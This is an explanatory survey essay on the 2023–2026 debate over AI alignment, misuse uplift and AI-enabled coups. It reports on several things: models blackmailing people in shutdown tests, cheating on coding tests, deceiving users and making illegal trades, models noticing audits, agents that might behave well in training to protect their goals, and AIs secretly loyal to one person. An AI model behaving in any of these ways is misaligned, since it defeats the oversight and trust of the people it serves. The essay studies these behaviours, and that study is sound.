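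In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares thought that the essay he was responding to confused knowing what people want with caring about it. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans eventually invented birth control, and someone watching squirrels reproduce would not have learned that a cleverer animal would do this. Soares also doubted that a theory developed on weak systems would hold when first applied to strong ones, since Newtonian mechanics failed at very high energies despite centuries of experimental support.

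Pope replied that Soares had only skimmed the essay and misread it. The essay's claim about values concerned the order in which a model learns things. If human values are easy for a model to absorb and act on, then as it grows more capable, it becomes aligned before it can destroy civilisation. Pope also rejected comparisons with evolution, which works by a very different process from gradient descent.

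Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, accepted that developers could shape AI systems below roughly human level, but had expected this and so did not count it as evidence about systems above that level. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, was likewise "very optimistic" about models not much smarter than the smartest people. Marks worried about smarter ones because of how developers reward them. Suppose a model learns that its reward depends on a thumbs-up button, and in training people press the button exactly when they are happy. The model might come to value happy people or pressed buttons, and developers could not tell which from its behaviour until one occurred without the other.

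Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the claim that each generation of AI models can control the next. The claim holds if every generation can make its successor truly aligned. But developers might manage only something weaker, such as monitoring a model closely enough to get useful work from it without a disaster. In that case, success with one generation would not guarantee success with the next, because a model could cooperate until its tasks became too hard for anyone to check.

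Byrnes expected future AI to learn quite differently from language models. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process removing it, and an AI that learned similarly might do the same. Belrose replied that the essay's arguments would hold for any AI whose circuits developers could adjust directly, not just language models.

Much of this dispute concerned systems that did not exist. Several critics already expected models near human level to be manageable, so good results from such models could support Belrose and Pope without refuting the critics. Bad results would have seriously weakened the optimists' case, and some appeared in early 2025.

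### Blackmail and deception in 2025

Concern centered on reinforcement learning because the classic argument held that systems trained to succeed would learn to seek power and deceive. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, described the warning signs in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks by getting around the tests. OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, though Anthropic removed most of it before release. Leike became nervous enough to write an internal memo.

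Most of these models would also blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. In the best-known test, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic called this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. The test's designers had set up the scenario to encourage blackmail, so it showed that models could do this but gave little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

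Garriga-Alonso read the evidence on deception differently in November 2025, when he argued that intent alignment was "basically happening". One of his examples was an Apollo Research test in which a model worked as a stock trader. The model received an illegal tip about a merger, and its manager told it that everyone was counting on it. It traded on the tip and concealed the reason. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had correctly guessed what its manager wanted but would never say aloud. The model almost never made such trades when the testers' instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions encouraged them. He also cited an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training a model against a lie detector that read its internal states cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

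If he was right about the trader, the test is reassuring about AI takeover but alarming about the people who direct AI, because an AI that breaks the law when it infers that its boss would like it to is intent aligned with the boss.

His readers disputed how obedient the models were. One pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own report, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to say if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. The model could not read the document but, instead of saying so, invented quotations that suited the request. Some readers called this lying and others an ordinary error, but either way the model did not do what the user wanted. None of these failures looked like scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate.

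Garriga-Alonso left his job in December. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

### What Anthropic's audits measured

For evidence, Leike relied on automated audits, calling them the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. In an audit, researchers give an auditing model a scenario to explore, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI that faces imminent shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditing model then tries to get the target model to misbehave, and a judge model scores the transcript. Because no person has to write each conversation, developers can test far more situations than they could by hand.

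By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much less misaligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Agentic misalignment fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Anthropic achieved this by fairly simple means, mainly extra training examples and prompts aimed at the problem. Leike concluded that developers could manage these faults while continuing to expand reinforcement learning.

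A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the audit. Anthropic used methods that look inside a model to estimate how much difference this made. For Opus 4.5, it also found and removed training data that made the model much more likely to notice tests. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it noticed the tests, its scores should then have got worse. Instead, the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is good evidence that the good behaviour did not depend mainly on noticing tests, although other parts of the training may also have improved, and Leike could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

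Audits can also miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that has ten million conversations a day would fail in about 30,000 of them. The rate could be higher still if the trials don't resemble real use.

Another weakness of the near-zero result for agentic misalignment is that Anthropic trained against the behaviour it was measuring, so the result may partly show that the model learned to avoid misbehaving in familiar situations. The broader fall in the audit scores, along with other tests and users' impressions, suggests it learned more than that. But a judge model can only mark down what it recognises as wrong, and nobody knows how to score an action that neither people nor judge models understand.

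*Have we already lost?* (2026) gave as one reason for optimism that improvised alignment methods had gone further than some people expected, even as models became better at noticing when they were being tested. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that more capable models were also better aligned. He thought the most important good news was that models showed little scheming or collusion, because this allowed developers to use models to monitor other models. But he also thought that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

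### Dalrymple's revision

The largest published change of mind came from David Dalrymple (davidad), who directed an AI safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

This was partly a return to an earlier opinion. Around 2012 Dalrymple had not worried about AI risk, because he expected a very intelligent system to become wise as well. DeepMind's Go programs changed his mind by showing that a machine could be brilliant at strategy and have no values. Language models changed it back. In Vals and Dalrymple's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), he explained that these models process all of human literature before they begin to optimise for goals,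 so they start out close enough to good values for further reflection and self-improvement to bring them closer. He still considered a risk of 5–8% unacceptable.

The evidence for this is hard to check. In Dalrymple and Gabriel Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), Dalrymple dated the change to between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He did not think existing tests captured it well, and relied on what he had learned from more than a thousand hours of conversation with models. Alfour objected that the models regularly tried to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceived users, and compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam.

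*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* presents two possibilities: either the models had fooled Dalrymple, one of the people who understood the risk best, or technical alignment was basically solved. A third possibility is that Dalrymple was right about current models but wrong about how far their good qualities will extend to later ones. By July 2026 he had lowered his estimate to under 5%, but he said in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he could not pass his evidence on to anyone else.

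His estimate also covers a narrower risk than it seems to, because Dalrymple does not want humans to keep control of the long-term future. He regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as inevitable and not necessarily bad. Someone who shared all his predictions but wanted humans to stay in charge would see a much larger risk. His estimate is therefore weak evidence that developers will keep AI under control, and a poor guide to how worried other researchers should be.

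### Why Hubinger and Leike still called the problem unsolved

Two months before Leike's post, his colleague Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document. Hubinger led the company's work on stress-testing alignment, and by September 2026 he was leading the Alignment Science team, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He did not dispute that current models were good. He wrote that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the future that Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over the one that a typical human would want.

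He disputed how much this showed about later models. He used a scale of difficulty that ran from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics. He thought alignment would be at the steam-engine level if developers only had to train away faults they could see, and he expected them to solve it in that case. But he thought there was little evidence against it being as hard as Apollo. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) placed the problem between the steam engine and Apollo. Its author had become less worried, mostly because of language models, but guessed that only 10–20% of the work was done.

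Hubinger saw supervising a system smarter than its supervisors as the most basic difficulty. When people can read and judge what a model did, its developer can correct any fault. People could still do this in late 2025, so developers had not yet faced that difficulty.

Hubinger also went back to three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, to which he had given probabilities of catastrophe at the start of 2024:

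| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen only in an easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, still the most worrying |

He had become more optimistic about the risk from pretraining, but most of his total risk estimate had always come from other sources.

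The misaligned characters seen so far were easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in the models' written reasoning and researchers could provoke them with invented scenarios. Hubinger thought models resorted to blackmail because they were imitating fictional AIs. A more capable model might instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character were misaligned, it would hide its misalignment much better.

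Hubinger's main worry was close to Omohundro's and Bostrom's original argument. Companies will want AI systems that can run a business for months or years. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with that, so training on such tasks rewards a model for seeking them. With enough of this training, the model may stop playing characters from its pretraining and become an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes its goals. It would then score well whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct them. Hubinger did not claim that this had begun, but he saw developers moving towards it.

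Leike agreed about the limit of the evidence, writing that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. He hoped developers would never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They would need only a model as good as they were at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. They could read and understand its work, and it could take on the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Leike thought such a model was close. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, and the team had made Claude's audits part of its work.

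Hubinger called using AI to do alignment research a very good plan but did not want to rely on it. The AI doing the research has to be aligned too, and in a race it might not have time to finish. Leike also reported little progress in training models on tasks where good work is hard to recognise, and much of alignment research involves such tasks. One reader added that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

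The two colleagues therefore agreed on most of the facts. They disagreed about whether AI systems that could be trusted to do research would arrive before problems that people could no longer check, and no measurement made by January 2026 could settle this.

Even if people can solve misalignment, they may not do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought safe AI was possible, but told Transformer that companies would not make it safe enough without regulation. Greenblatt thought the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and spent heavily on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

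### Why steerable models worry people too

Leike concluded, optimistically, that simple changes to training had large effects on how a model behaves. But he also wrote in a footnote to *Alignment is not solved* that training an equally capable but malicious Claude "would be pretty easy".

Both follow from the fact that the same training methods can give a model good or bad dispositions. This is reassuring if the main fear is an AI whose goals nobody can change, but much less so if the worry is about who changes them.

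The disagreement over jailbreaks, another name for adversarial prompts, had already raised this point in 2023. Belrose and Pope argued that jailbreaks didn't show AI to be uncontrollable, since a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling it. Pope had compared a model to a table-tennis ball hit back and forth by developers and users, because it tends to obey whoever acted on it last. Marks answered that the developer had still failed, because it wanted a model that would refuse no matter what users wrote. Both sides were right, and a model that anyone can redirect is good evidence of a misuse problem but not of AI takeover.

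Pope also drew a political conclusion. Governments and companies have always had to rely on people, who can refuse orders, quit or leak. If AI is easier to control than people, those with the most money can buy large amounts of loyal intelligence. Pope feared that a society that became centralised enough this way would never recover.

Others who became optimistic about alignment made similar changes to their priorities. Garriga-Alonso listed bioterrorism and making sure that nobody became "God-Emperor Forever" among the problems that deserved attention next, along with animal suffering and the welfare of AI systems. One participant in the 2023 discussion had lowered their estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe from about 10% to under 5%, and said that most of the remaining uncertainty came from governance and misuse. In 2026, Dalrymple listed five sources of remaining risk, which included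 biological misuse and a military first strike as well as the possibility that he was wrong about the models' wisdom.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that AI takeover would remain likely even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because not everyone would use it. Someone who wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues that goal above everything else, and a few people would build one just to see what happened.

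## How misuse became a tested risk, 2023 to 2026

A model that reliably does what people ask will also help people who ask for something harmful. In 2023 the case for this risk rested mostly on argument. By December 2026, companies, academics and a government institute had tested how much help models give, and found much clearer effects in computing than in laboratory biology.

At the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) for a general audience. The paper sorted the dangers into four groups by cause. It listed malicious use first, followed by AI races, accidents in organisations and, last, rogue AIs, which included the classic misalignment argument. Dafoe had also named four sources of catastrophe in 2018, but attacks by small groups were not among them.

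Hendrycks and colleagues gave bioterrorism as their first example of misuse. They recalled Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group like that has the motive for a much larger attack but may lack the skill. They cited an estimate that about 30,000 people were able to create new pathogens, and argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. By their reasoning, if AI assistants gave the skill to a hundred times as many people, the risk would be a hundred times as high.

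The argument about misuse does not depend on what goals a machine might form. A reader who finds Omohundro's chess robot far-fetched can still accept that terrorists exist and that few of them are trained virologists. The problem was also familiar to security officials, who already dealt with the people who might do the harm. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that AI would make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably would not change their goals.

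Researchers could also test the argument on models that already existed. They measure uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person attempting a harmful task, compared with other available tools. If a search engine would have been just as useful, there is no uplift. A model noticing the test matters less here than in an alignment audit, because misuse testers mainly want to know what the model can do, and they can switch off its safeguards and ask it to help. The tests may still underestimate a model's abilities, because testers may not know how to draw them out, and a model could in principle hide them.

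None of this makes misuse more likely or more destructive. People who give misuse more weight may mean that it has become more likely, that it is easier to measure than misalignment, or that it could cause an existential catastrophe. It is clearly easier to measure. Whether it has become more likely depends on the kind of attack, and the tests have very little bearing on whether it could cause an existential catastrophe.

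### Thresholds in company policy

AI companies built misuse tests into their rules for releasing models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Under these policies, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and tests new models for them. If a model has one, the company must add safeguards before release. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second system that blocks dangerous conversations, or better protect the model's weights from theft.

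OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra met this standard. According to SecurityWeek, the rating meant that OpenAI had to add safeguards before releasing the model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra then declined 91.5% of attempts to talk it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though attackers can try again after a refusal.

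These policies also covered some ways of losing control of AI, but they suited misuse especially well because a company can specify a harmful task and test whether a model helps with it. Staff then had to produce new evidence about misuse for each major model, whatever they thought about the long-run danger from misaligned AI.

Research plans also depended partly on which dangers AI developers could do something about. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AGI safety, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. The report focused on these two as the most significant and addressable risks of severe harm. It left society at large to deal with harms that arise from interactions among many people and AI systems, with no single one at fault, such as a gradual loss of human control over political decisions.

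### The biology trials

The first public studies of biological uplift, by Soice and colleagues in 2023 and by teams at RAND and OpenAI in 2024, examined whether chatbots helped people plan or find information. The RAND and OpenAI teams found no statistically significant advantage for people who used chatbots. The few studies in laboratories were either short or had ten participants or fewer.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, in small internal trials, Anthropic's models gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This was one reason Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025.

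By then, models were doing better than specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, pointed out that nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI helped novices solve biology problems on a computer. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, were given questions and programming tasks from eight problem sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert results, though the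 experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Results in the laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know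 which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on most other measures. In the task of growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, called this a positive trend in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

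Part of the gap between on-screen and lab results probably exists because handling cells without contaminating them is a manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that novices would have had trouble noticing, such as recommending the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The main result does not rule out that AI helped, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in four.

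The trial does count against a very large effect. Its pooled estimate makes an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for those users and models, while Hendrycks and colleagues had expected AI assistants to increase the number of capable people by orders of magnitude. But they were writing about future systems, and the trial, most of which took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, is much weaker evidence about those. A better model might stop recommending the wrong materials, though it might help less with poor manual technique. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case and noted that experts can better judge and use what a model tells them. Because the trial tested novices, it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

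In other ways the participants had an easier job than an attacker would. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The five people who succeeded without AI therefore did not show that they could do the same work without a supplied laboratory.

Uplift in a trial also need not raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Hendrycks and colleagues' proportional rule would give a fivefold rise. One possible reason for the difference is that most novices don't want to cause an outbreak, while some of the people who might cause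 one are already skilled.

Anthropic acted before there was proof of uplift in the laboratory. In late 2026 it had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

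### The network tests

Cyberattacks are easier to study because a whole attack can take place inside a simulated network, without human novices or physical materials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 and later renamed to emphasise security, had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. Its cyber tests began with short puzzles and moved on to "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps.

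AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a small company network with weak defences. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' tasks. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

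AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It followed many recommended security practices and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
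| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, less than half the figures for GPT-6 Astra. The head of AISI had expected the cyber range to last much longer.

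AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zero Energy also had no active defenders. The results therefore show what the models could do for someone who had bypassed their safeguards and was attacking an unmonitored network. Even so, the models improved very quickly between April and December, and other testers saw a similar trend. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, used real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model solved any in the top category.

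Companies can't easily avoid this by leaving hacking out of a model's training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that models increasingly gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks as a by-product of getting better in general at programming and working without supervision. The same improvements make models useful to ordinary customers.

Outside the tests, software makers fixed flaws at record rates in the summer of 2026, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks by September, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By early November, the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces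 ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later, Britain's cyber agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This fits the earlier reports. Attackers were using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and did not need the thousands of new flaws that AI was finding. The announcement is good evidence that misuse was happening, but weaker evidence that AI had increased the total harm, since some of these attackers would have attacked without it.

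### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

A model that can find software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. In his July essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) thought that AI would probably help defenders more in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies gain more from adding features than from fixing bugs. If AI makes programming almost free, they can do both. Hospitals and town halls often can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks day and night, but they could afford AI agents to do it. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs behave as intended. Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, accepted that attackers might gain more in the short run because they may adopt AI earlier.

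Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre made the best case against this in September. As Martin reported, Chismon argued that attackers can use AI more freely because they can tell whether an attack has worked and lose little if it fails. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on systems that people are using. If an AI agent installs a faulty update, it can shut down a company's network just as an attacker could. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defence down. Chismon thought the problem of making autonomous defence safe enough to use was still unsolved.

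Barak described what AI could do for defenders, while Chismon described what organisations could safely let it do. Both may be right if attackers have the advantage for some years and then lose it. The evidence up to December 2026 fits Chismon's account of the near term better. The two newest models compromised Zero Energy every time, even though it followed good practice. But it lacked the constant AI monitoring that Barak was counting on, so the test can't show how a network with that monitoring would fare.

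Barak also argued more generally that greater computing power should help the side that has more of it, and that well-meaning people can make sure they have more than criminals. This seems less reassuring when an attack on a fairly secure network costs $168. Defenders have to protect many networks, including those whose owners have done nothing to secure them, while an attacker can pick one.

Barak was less sure about biology. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, and has to make and spread a weapon without anyone noticing, which helps explain why biological attacks are very rare. But biological weapons may depend more on information than other weapons of mass destruction do, because many potential attackers could get the materials and equipment. Barak wanted governments to prepare by detecting outbreaks early, developing vaccines quickly, stocking protective equipment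 and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Hendrycks and colleagues were more pessimistic. They argued that attackers have the advantage in biology because a disease can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defence. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but making a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer, so a small uplift for biological attackers could matter more than a large one for cyberattackers.

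Refusals by AI models may give only temporary protection against cyber and biological misuse. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber tests, down from six to ten months a year earlier. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the leading models' most recent gains as quickly. If they do, safeguards on the leading models would delay an attacker by about half a year. Barak likewise described refusals on biological questions as a way to gain time to build other defences.

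### Whether misuse could be existential

Company thresholds and uplift trials deal with harms far smaller than human extinction. Barak counted misuse as catastrophic if it would radically worsen the course of events for the world or the United States, which could include a disaster from which people recover. By 2026, someone who cared about any attack that might kill a million people could reasonably have ranked misuse higher among AI risks, though there was less reason to do so for someone who cared only about existential catastrophes.

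Hendrycks and colleagues argued that an engineered pandemic could be existential because its makers might design the pathogen to be deadlier and more contagious than any natural disease. It would have to be much worse than the Black Death, which by their figures killed about 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today, and from which humanity recovered. A novice who produces a known virus in a laboratory is still far from making a pathogen that leaves no survivors or prevents recovery. A few skilled people with a much better model might get closer, but the published trials did not test that.

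A cyberattack is even less likely to end humanity directly, but it could contribute to an existential catastrophe by starting a war or helping someone take control of a state. Hendrycks and colleagues' category of malicious use includes the possibility of a government using AI for surveillance and censorship to make its power irreversible. Biology trials and tests on simulated company networks can't measure how likely that is.

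## How concentrated power became a research subject, 2024 to 2026

The case for fearing that someone will use AI to take over a country has rested mostly on argument and invented scenarios. The fear dates back to at least 2017, when, according to *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk to oppose a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers worked out in much more detail how someone might take power with AI, who was most likely to try and what might stop them.

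### Racing to keep AI from a rival

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made one of the best-known arguments about who would control advanced AI in a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought it plausible that AI systems could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He wrote that vast numbers of them might then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and that the country that controlled them would gain a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to build such systems quickly, before China did.

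Aschenbrenner also took misalignment seriously. He thought that moving fast early would give the United States time to be cautious later. If it were a year or two ahead, it could use part of that lead to make its systems safe, but a lead of only a month or two would leave little room to slow down.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei worried that the leading country might become very hard to catch, because each generation of AI helps build the next. He wanted to stop any authoritarian state from reaching that point first. His main recommendation was to stop selling China advanced chips and the tools for making them. This would lengthen the American lead by slowing China, which is less dangerous than speeding up, but it makes AI safer only if the leader spends the extra time on safety.

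An invented example shows how this fear can lead both sides to take more risk than either wants. Two countries are equally close to building a superintelligence. If one rushes and the other is careful, the one that rushes finishes first. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance. The country that finishes first causes a disaster with 20% probability if it rushed and 10% if it was careful. Each country thinks a victory for its rival would be as bad as a disaster. One country's chance of a bad outcome is then:

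| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 55% | 100% |
| Country rushes | 20% | 60% |

Rushing looks better for each country, whatever its rival does. But if both rush, each has a 60% chance of a bad outcome instead of 55%, and the chance of a disaster rises from 10% to 20%. If neither country minded the other winning, neither would have a reason to rush, because rushing never makes a disaster less likely. In this example, the fear that a rival will control AI creates the extra risk of an accident.

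How well this fits real countries depends mostly on whether one of them could win so completely. If the loser could catch up within a few months, countries would have much less to fear from finishing second and less reason to rush. The argument also depends on whether a country's own government can be trusted with that much power. A national project built to win the race would put the world's most powerful AI under the control of a few officials, and in 2025 researchers began to examine what those officials might do with it.

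### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from much the same point Pope made in 2023, that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters because a few battalions have sometimes taken a country when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

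Davidson and colleagues considered AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. Such systems would outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and could run robots that replace soldiers. Someone who controlled them might not need human helpers.

The simplest way is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, and this could happen without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis, for example, an army might hurry to buy robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders. Human soldiers can face the same ambiguity, but they don't all resolve it the same way.

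A leader could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues thought the head of an AI project was the person most likely to do this. Today it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object, but a chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems could simply order it. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to the next.

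The other danger is exclusive access, which would matter even if the government and army used little AI. Someone with sole access to the best AI for hacking or weapons research could take over other people's military systems or secretly build new ones. Davidson and colleagues expected access to narrow as costs rose and fewer developers could compete. They also expected it to narrow inside each developer, because many employees can use the newest models only because their work is needed to build the next ones, and AI could take over that work.

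An elected leader could use the same advantages more gradually. Governments rarely enforce every law in full because they don't have the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts checked for the smallest violation and leave supporters alone, and each resulting prosecution might be legal.

### The Reeves scenario and its safeguards

Davidson and colleagues combined these dangers in a story set in 2030. The US government merges the country's most advanced AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI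 workforce carries out the plan.

The project is so far ahead that no outside tester can find the loyalty. The army deploys drones, tanks and communications networks that all have it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

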